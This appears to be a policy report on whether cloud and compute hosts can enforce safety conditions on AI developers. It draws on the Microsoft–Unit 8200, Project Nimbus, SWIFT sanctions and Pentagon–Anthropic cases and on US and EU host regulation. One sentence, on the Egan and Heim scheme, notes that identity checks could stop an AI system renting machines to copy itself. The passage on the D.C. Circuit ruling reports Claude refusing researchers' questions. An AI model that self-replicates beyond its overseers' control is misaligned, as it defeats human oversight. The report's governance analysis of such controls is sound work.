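On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review on 15 August and pointed out that its standard terms prohibited this use. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

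In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had reviewed its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records confirmed that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments.

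A host can therefore enforce a condition without reading its customer's data, but it may need somebody else to tell it where to look. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that the ministry broke its terms, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services*. Even after the later review, Microsoft could not say what the recordings contained, because nobody had examined them. It dealt with this partly by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

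Microsoft may also have had trouble getting information from its staff. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites an Israeli press report that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's work. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. An independent host would face a similar risk, since the employees who know a customer best often have the most to gain from keeping it. Microsoft has since set up an anonymous channel for staff concerns and promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts.

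The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. CBS News reports that the unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls in the Netherlands, and that the data appeared to leave the country within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the move would take time and effort but was unlikely to paralyse the unit's work.

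A developer could move a model's weights much more easily than the unit could move its data. A one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, one four-thousandth of what the unit reportedly moved. If a public investigation lasted several weeks, a developer would have plenty of time to copy its weights, though finding other chips to run them on would be harder.

Most of the ministry's business with Microsoft continued. A spokesperson for the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid said that Microsoft had disabled "only a small subset of services to only one unit", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This limited Microsoft's losses. Employees, investors and human rights groups had also been pressing it to act, and a company under such pressure may lose less from a small suspension than from doing nothing.

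### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Since 2021, Google and Amazon have shared Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. According to The Wire, leaked documents indicate that the contract forbids the companies to restrict Israel's access as Microsoft did, even if their policies change. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection because they expected pressure on the companies from their employees and shareholders.

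The Intercept (2024) found that Nimbus runs under "adjusted" terms of service that Google and the Israeli government drafted together. Google disputes some of the reporting on the contract, and its spokesperson said that a tender document doesn't reflect the final agreement, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Engadget also cites a Guardian report that Microsoft lost the contract partly because it refused some of Israel's terms.

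In November 2026, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. The department had told Amazon that it intended to use the company's Rekognition software for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian* points out that Amazon has barred the police from using Rekognition since 2020. Amazon told the Guardian that it lacked "visibility" into its customers' work. If the report is right, though, Amazon didn't need to inspect the department's work to learn of the intended use, because the department had already disclosed it.

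Israel isn't a large customer for Amazon. The entire Nimbus contract, paid in a single year, would have been 1.1% of Amazon's 2024 cloud revenue of about $108 billion. Publicity was also intense, with years of protests by the companies' own staff. The outcome was most likely different because Israel foresaw the danger and, before signing, negotiated away the providers' right to suspend service. A leading AI developer could ask for the same term. Amazon could still respond to the latest report, since Microsoft took 50 days to act, but the contract may leave it little room to do so.

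### SWIFT and sanctioned banks

SWIFT is the nearest existing equivalent of a neutral host that enforces rules. It runs the network that more than 11,000 banks and other institutions use to send each other payment instructions, but it doesn't hold or move the money. It is a cooperative owned by its users, so no single bank controls it. It is based in Belgium and must obey EU law.

For years, SWIFT refused to choose which banks to exclude. In early 2012, American campaigners and members of Congress pressed it to disconnect Iranian banks over Iran's nuclear programme. SWIFT waited until 15 March, when the EU banned it from serving banks on an official list, and disconnected about 30 banks two days later. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, SWIFT rejected calls to disconnect Russian banks and said it would not make such decisions on its own in response to political pressure.

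After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU passed a law requiring SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. The list was published on 2 March, and SWIFT disconnected the banks on 12 March. The law left out Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European countries paid for Russian oil and gas through them. Sberbank was not disconnected until June. Even with a legal duty in place, the banks that would have been most costly to cut off got more time.

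Cutting banks off was easy for SWIFT in most of these cases. The EU wrote the condition, judged who had broken it and named the banks, so SWIFT did not have to detect violations and only had to close the connections. SWIFT also had little business at stake. Iranian institutions sent about 2 million of its roughly 4 billion messages in 2010, or 0.05%, and Russia's share before the invasion was roughly 1–2%. The banks also had no equally good competitor to move to. A compute host, by contrast, would have to compete with other hosts and might depend on one developer for a third of its revenue.

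The banks and their customers found inferior substitutes for SWIFT. Iranian companies used exchange houses, middlemen and barter. Russian banks could use a messaging system that Russia's central bank had started building in 2014, and companies could switch to Russian banks still on SWIFT. Most of the Iranian banks returned to SWIFT in 2016, after the nuclear agreement took effect and the law changed.

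SWIFT was less neutral in 2018, when it suspended some Iranian banks although EU law no longer required it to. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran, restored its sanctions and warned that it could penalise SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The EU had forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT cited the stability of the financial system as its reason for the suspensions. An independent compute host might face similar conflicts if it served developers in several countries, or if it operated outside the United States but relied on American chips.

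### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Governments can also pressure a developer directly. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

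Talks failed in late February 2026, and President Trump ended the government's use of Claude, with six months to wind it down. About an hour later, according to the blogger thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that nobody who did business with the department could use its products in any capacity. OpenAI accepted a contract with the department that night.

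Anthropic, the supplier, was trying to keep two conditions on how a powerful customer used its product. An independent host would be in much the same position. The customer found a replacement within hours, then used its other powers to punish Anthropic. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's other business was far more serious than the loss of the contract, which was worth only about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

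Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the department, so his announcement, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered the department's own supply chain. All three hosts said within days that their customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

The three companies had good commercial reasons to do so. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which they share with Oracle, is worth up to $9 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three totaled about $276 billion by November, all for periods that began after the designation. None of the three appears to have used the dispute as a reason to stop Anthropic's training or to withdraw Claude from ordinary customers.

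The department had relied on two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, a federal court in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The other law covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it on 25 September by two votes to one.

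The D.C. Circuit majority didn't think Anthropic had to be hostile for the designation to stand. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November.

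This reasoning could apply to an independent host. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the court focused on whether a supplier might deny or limit functions that the government considers necessary. A host with the right to switch off a model that the military uses might count as such a supplier, even if it had good reasons for doing so. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, also warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. A host could reduce the risk by exempting government work from its cut-offs, but its conditions might then not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

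The department could stop using Claude and push its contractors to do the same, but it could not cut off other users this way. Even its own withdrawal was slow, with a deadline of 30 September for ending all work that involved Anthropic.

### The June 2026 export directive

The US government stopped two models much faster in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its customers worldwide, reportedly in response to an export-control directive that allowed only US nationals to have access, even among Anthropic's own staff (Solicitors Journal, 2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. The government cited national security, but the specific concern was still unclear three days later.

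Anthropic probably cut off Americans, which the reported directive didn't require, because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. A government that wants a narrow restriction may get a much wider one if the company can't separate permitted users from the rest.

Anthropic cut off access to the two models under the government's legal authority. It could do this because customers use the models over the internet and don't have copies of the weights. Solicitors Journal contrasts this with the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because the software was freely available around the world. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could not have withdrawn them.

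Anthropic could also switch off two models and leave its others running. Most hosts can't single out one model, and a hyperscaler that sells Claude could withdraw a model only from its own service. The developer is the obvious company for a government to approach if it wants one model stopped everywhere, but compute hosts matter more if the developer doesn't obey.

A legal order also makes it cheaper for a supplier to cut off a customer. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London analysed the standard terms of leading AI vendors and found that many vendors can suspend service where the law requires it, according to a summary in Solicitors Journal. The terms often excuse the vendor from providing the service after a government order, while the customer usually still has to pay. A host that suspended a developer on its own judgement might face a lawsuit and lose the rent.

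### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Evidence | Time to action | Size of the party cut off | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Violent posts and the Capitol riot | Public posts | 4 days after the riot | Tiny share of Amazon's revenue | New host after about five weeks |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Newspaper investigation | Business records and the newspaper's report | 50 days | Small | Data reportedly moved; Amazon the planned destination |
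| SWIFT and Iranian banks, 2012 | EU law | Official list | 2 days | About 0.05% of messages | Middlemen and barter; most banks reconnected in 2016 |
| SWIFT and Russian banks, 2022 | EU law after the invasion of Ukraine | Official list | 10 days after publication | All Russian users together roughly 1–2% of messages | Russian messaging system and unlisted banks |
| Defense Department and Anthropic, 2026 | Dispute over limits on military use | Anthropic's terms and refusals by Claude | Announcement within hours; about seven months to phase out Claude | Contract worth 1.2% of Anthropic's half-year revenue | Department signed with OpenAI; Anthropic sued |
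| Export directive and Anthropic, 2026 | Reported government order | Not public by 15 June | Within days of Fable 5's launch | All customers of two models | Anthropic disabled both models worldwide |

A common view is that providers act when the customer is small, the law requires it or publicity is intense. The times when they refused are as useful for testing this as the times when they acted:

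| Decision | Small customer? | Legal duty? | Intense publicity? | Did the provider cut the customer off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Parler | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Amazon and Google, Nimbus | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| SWIFT, Iran 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWIFT, Russia 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SWIFT, Iran 2018 | Yes | No, but a threat of US penalties | Yes | Partly |
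| SWIFT, Russia 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for listed banks |
| Three hyperscalers, Anthropic 2026 | No | Only for defence work | Yes | Only for defence work |

Providers acted against customers every time the law required it or they faced a credible threat of penalties, and they went no further than the government demanded. Without that pressure, they cut off a small customer in two of four cases. All four drew intense publicity, so bad publicity was not enough, even when the customer was small. Contract terms seem to matter too, since Amazon and Microsoft had clear rights to suspend Parler and Unit 8200, while Israel reportedly removed that right from the Nimbus contract.

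Eight decisions are too few for firm conclusions, and all eight are famous. Publicity looks important partly because nobody hears about a host that quietly ignores a breach. Hosts also suspend many small customers for spam, fraud and unpaid bills without making the news. The table probably understates how often providers enforce their rules against small customers and how often they overlook breaches by large ones.

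No provider in the table voluntarily cut off a customer that supplied a large part of its revenue. There also seems to be no public example of a host cutting off a leading AI developer on safety grounds, though the host and developer could easily keep a short suspension private. Musk claimed in a post that SpaceX had the right to reclaim its compute, but SpaceX has since agreed to rent Anthropic more machines.

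## Laws that place safety duties on hosts

In every case above where the law required a provider to cut someone off, the provider did so. But as of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union seems to require hosts to check whether developers train their models safely. The main AI safety laws apply to developers, and the strictest new duties on hosts depend on which country a customer comes from.

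### How a legal duty changes the host's choice

A law can set the safety condition so that the host doesn't have to negotiate for it. Israel reportedly used its bargaining power to remove Google's and Amazon's right to restrict its access before it signed the Nimbus contract, but a customer can't negotiate away a duty set by statute.

A law also binds competing hosts, so a customer gains less by leaving. Inspections make it more likely that somebody discovers a breach the host ignored. In the earlier strong-market example, suppose a law cut the chance of the customer leaving from 50% to 5% and raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 50%. The loss from exposure needed to make enforcement worthwhile for the host would then fall from $88 billion to $1.8 billion. Few fines are that large, but losing the right to buy new chips could cost a big host more.

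A host that suspends a customer because the law requires it has a good defence if the customer sues. Courts generally don't make a company perform a contract when doing so would be illegal. The defence is strongest when a government names the customer, as the EU did when it listed the banks that SWIFT had to disconnect, and weaker when the host has to judge for itself whether the customer broke a rule.

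Penalties for inaction can make a host too cautious. Banks sometimes close the accounts of charities and small money-transfer companies because checking them costs more than the accounts bring in. A compute host might likewise turn away a small laboratory instead of investigating it. This risk is a good reason to apply the duty only above a compute threshold.

### Earlier attempts, from 2023 to 2025

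*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a scheme adapted from banking. Egan and Heim pointed out that American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. Under their scheme, a host would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and check the identity of any customer whose total exceeded a threshold set by the government. It would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The government could then order the host to refuse some of those customers.

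Egan and Heim preferred this to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. A host can cut off rented compute at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They add that identity checks could also stop an AI system from renting machines by itself to run more copies of itself.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, since a dangerous model could just as well come from an American developer. The department does not appear to have finished the rule, and the rule lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

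California's SB 1047 came closest to a safety duty on hosts. It covered operators of clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples. The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
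- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- check the information again each time a repeat customer used that much compute
- log the customer's access and keep records of its own checks for seven years
- promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models

The bill required a host to be able to shut a customer down but did not say when it should do so, so a host would still have needed a contract with a safety condition or a court order. The penalties were also small. A host would have paid at most $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million for a series of related ones, which is less than 1% of the $1.8 billion in the example.

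Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto is weak evidence about whether the duties on hosts would have worked.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 used export licences instead. It allowed approved companies to build data centres abroad under a single authorisation if they met conditions such as keeping at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Commerce Department split the programme in two partly because different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, run its security software and use the compute. Any safety law for hosts will also have to deal with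 this division of roles. At an Anthropic Direct site, for example, the building's operator, the chips' owner and Anthropic could each claim that the duty belonged to another.

The diffusion rule also controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

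### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting the same chips in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the centre provides more than a set amount of compute to certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

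The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. A host could use TPP in a contract to avoid the earlier problem that switching to 8-bit training doubles a chip's rated speed.

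The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a leading model.

The rule works mainly through the host's need for more chips:

1. Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, the supplier asks what checks the host makes on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. It has to keep a record of the answers.
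2. If the host can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and says that BIS would presume the supplier knew of a violation.
3. After delivery, the host itself needs a licence before it starts providing a covered customer with compute above the limit, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
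4. Hosts that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk losing access to future chips.

A growing host would find it hard to ignore the threat of being unable to buy chips. CoreWeave planned to spend about three times its expected revenue on equipment and buildings in 2026, and it would have to abandon most of its plans without them.

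The government has already used a similar penalty. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, on its Entity List, which restricts the American technology a company can buy. Megaspeed faced allegations of helping supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce listed Megaspeed only after a scandal at Nvidia, its supplier, had drawn wide attention to the company. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, but the delay suggests that publicity can affect how quickly an agency acts, as it does for a private host.

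Much of this system could enforce a safety condition if the rule applied to customers without an evaluation certificate instead of customers with a Chinese parent company. The rule would also need to count compute differently, because it adds up a customer's access only within one data centre or across linked ones. A customer that rented 700 H100 chips from each of two unconnected hosts would apparently stay below the limit at both.

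The system also depends on export law, which mostly concerns chips outside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the new control as applying to operators of non-US data centres. Covering a Texas host that rents to an American developer would require a different law.

Even for foreign data centres, the legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. In December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said in a statement supporting a bill on remote access that BIS had "no authority to require a license". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now claims its restrictions have covered this kind of rental since 2023. If a court disagreed, hosts that had cut off customers under the rule could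 face arguments over whether the law had required them to do so.

### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this uncertainty. It would bring remote access under the main export-control law, according to the text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill would let BIS write rules but does not specify which chips or customers they should cover, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

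Two other bills were closer to becoming law. On 4 December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and includes provisions against Chinese AI companies using such chips remotely. Eastland describes a sales ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban on both sales and remote access.
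- The Chip Security Act would tell Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has already announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its own tracking software.

Tracking could help an international safety scheme to count chips, but it wouldn't show what a developer was training on them.

Congress is also considering H.R. 9183, which would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report each site's environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains. The agency could fine operators whose reports were more than six months late. A safety law could copy this structure and also require operators to report each customer's total compute.

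### Safety laws that bind developers

California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed SB 1047, dropped that bill's duties on cluster operators. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also binds large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the same pattern.

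The EU AI Act places its duties on the company that offers a model, which it calls the provider. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that rents its machines needs its host's help to meet this last duty. The host may therefore have to accept new security terms in its contract, but it doesn't have to check whether the provider has evaluated the model.

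The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act applies more directly to the hosting industry, but its aims are different. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) says the Act responds to a shortage of data centres and to dependence on a few cloud companies from outside the EU. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposal to strengthen Europe's "cloud and AI ecosystem", and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) lists competitiveness, capacity and independence among its aims. None of these aims would require a host to supervise training.

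| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | What a host must check, report or stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce rule on remote access | In force | Chip suppliers and foreign data-centre operators | Check who owns its customers; stop unlicensed access above the limit |
| Remote Access Security Act | House passed it; not yet law | Nobody until BIS writes rules | Depends on those rules |
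| AI OVERWATCH Act | Expected in the defence bill | Chip sellers and probably hosts | Probably stop remote access by Chinese AI companies |
| Chip Security Act | Expected in the defence bill | Probably chip exporters | Probably allow chip tracking |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Developer | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developer | Nothing if the host only rents out machines |
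| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposal | Not yet settled | Apparently nothing about safe training |

Several of these laws use a compute threshold that a host could help check, but the thresholds differ greatly. The right-hand column below compares them with the 220,000-chip cluster described earlier.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for one model | 1.3 days of the cluster's work |
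| SB 53, SB 1047 and the diffusion rule's control on weights | 10²⁶ operations for one model | 13 days |
| SB 1047's duties on cluster operators | Peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second | Less than half the cluster |
| Diffusion rule's exception for small exports | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 H100 chips |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | About 750 H100 chips |

A simple improvement would be to require hosts to notify the regulator when a customer's training appears to pass 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could compare the notice with the developer's own filings. Hosts already hold most of the necessary records, so this would cost them little, and they wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe.

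### Competition law

A single host can usually refuse a customer for its own reasons, unless it dominates the market. Several hosts that agree to refuse the same customer face much greater legal risk, and in the United States a good motive may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a case in which a society of professional engineers had banned its members from bidding competitively. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

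Joint refusals to supply a company aren't always illegal, but courts are most suspicious when the group has market power or controls something that the excluded company needs to compete. An agreement to cut off a developer would therefore be risky for the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, especially because four of them also develop AI models.

Hosts can reduce the risk by using a published standard from an independent body and each deciding separately whether to serve a customer. A law requiring every host to refuse customers without a certificate reduces it further, because the hosts don't have to agree on anything.

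Hosts also need legal protection to share information. If they pool their records to catch a training run split between them, each could learn how much compute its rivals are selling and to whom. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what hosts may share under competition law. One model is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which already protects banks that share information about suspected money laundering under set conditions.

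### Secrecy and mistaken suspensions

A host's records can include personal data, such as the names and login addresses of a developer's employees. EU data-protection law allows a company to process such data when EU or national law requires it, but a foreign government's demand doesn't count as such a requirement. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what many cloud companies can voluntarily tell the government about their customers, with exceptions for emergencies. A host that wanted to report a suspicious training run might therefore need a law allowing it to. Such a law could limit reports to the customer's identity, chip-hours and type of work, so the host wouldn't have to hand over code or users' conversations.

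A customer may also sue over a mistaken suspension. In Britain, Jayesh Shah sued the bank HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed several of his payments in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering. The bank won in 2012 after showing that its staff had genuinely held the suspicion. The money-laundering law helped HSBC because it required the bank to report its suspicion and wait for permission before making the payments.

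British banks that ask for permission to process a suspicious transaction normally get an answer, or can proceed without one, within seven working days. A compute law could use a similar procedure. The host would report a suspected breach and pause new training jobs, and the regulator would have a week to extend the pause. The law would protect a host from lawsuits if the host had reasonable evidence and followed the procedure. The time limit would also keep a mistake from stopping the developer's work for months.

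This protection may not apply abroad. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Chinese companies to sue organisations that help carry out certain foreign sanctions against them. A host with assets in both countries could face penalties in the United States for serving a Chinese customer and a lawsuit in China for refusing it. In Europe, officials might object to a neutral host that answered only to an American regulator, because the proposed EU act aims to keep access to important AI from depending on foreign governments. Solicitors Journal expects Brussels to see the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic as support for its plans.

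### Would developers move their work?

A common objection is that duties on hosts would drive developers to countries with weaker rules. Export controls provide evidence of this. After the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to rent compute to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips may have reached China illegally, so the import figures probably overstate the move to rented compute.

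The United States then extended its rules to follow the demand. The November rule requires licences for chips sent to those four countries and Brazil, except for those going to US companies if the supplier reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, so the US government can attach conditions to them in many countries. It has much less power over chips that China designs and makes for itself.

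Chinese companies had a strong reason to move because they couldn't legally buy the best chips at home. A developer facing a two-week evaluation would gain much less by moving. It would have to find a large cluster abroad during a shortage, and perhaps justify to its investors a move made to avoid a safety test. I expect a mild duty would cause little relocation, but a rule that delayed models for a year could cause much more.

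Developer-owned sites are a bigger gap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centres and train their own models in them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute, but the estimate doesn't separate the compute that owners use for their own models from the compute they rent out.

A law that applied only to rented compute would therefore cover most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training but much less of Google's, Meta's or SpaceX's. Few developers would spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres just to avoid the law, but a developer already planning its own sites would have one more reason to build them.

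Heim and colleagues would close this gap by also applying the rules to internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by not listing itself as a customer. SB 1047 partly did this by requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models. But the developer would then be supervising itself, so a regulator would need its own way to check the records, such as a sealed power meter or an on-site inspector.

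## Ownership, funding and appeals for an independent host

A developer that owns its machines would be supervising itself under most laws aimed at hosts. Renting from one of today's large hosts creates a milder version of the same problem, because many of them train their own models or own shares in the developers they host.

### Suppliers that are also rivals, investors and customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its models, Forlini reports. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that they could use what they learn about its business and compute requirements to compete with it. Enforcement would increase this risk, because a host that checks a limit on training has to know how much compute a developer uses and when.

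Suppliers also finance their customer. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to Observer, the chip maker AMD may buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips go into service. Such ties, like Amazon's stake in Anthropic, can mean that a supplier loses more than rent if it suspends service.

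When a rival switches off a developer's machines, it is hard to tell whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons, because the result is the same. Suppose hosts investigate 1,000 suspected breaches, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The suspension rates below are invented.

| Host | Dangerous cases suspended | Harmless cases suspended | Share of suspensions that were justified |
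| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |
| Trains a rival model | 90 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 20% |
| Owns shares in the customer | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 77% |

Outsiders should doubt suspensions by a host that competes with the developer. They should trust suspensions by a host that has invested in the developer, but worry about the 70 dangerous cases it let pass. Amazon and Google are both rivals and investors, so outsiders can't be sure whether they are biased toward suspending too often or too rarely.

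Requiring a host to prove each breach wouldn't fully prevent it from using enforcement for commercial advantage, because it could still choose which breaches to act on and when. For example, SpaceX, which trains Grok, could overlook ten real breaches by Anthropic, then suspend it for the eleventh a week before Anthropic released a better model.

### Five ways to own and run a host

| Design | Who appoints the managers | Who pays | Who decides on a breach | How it could fail |
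| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company barred from building models | Shareholders | Investors at first, then customers | Managers, unless the contract names a panel | Managers protect the largest tenant's rent |
| Cooperative owned by customers | The developers that use it | Members, in proportion to use | A board of members, or a panel | Members forgive each other's breaches or turn on one member |
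| Trustee holding title to the chips | Whoever sets up the trust, and later the trustees | Lenders and tenants | The trustee, from a list of events | Somebody keeps the power to overrule the trustee |
| Regulated utility | Shareholders, within the regulator's rules | Customers, at prices the regulator sets | The regulator | The regulator grows too close to the company or to politicians |
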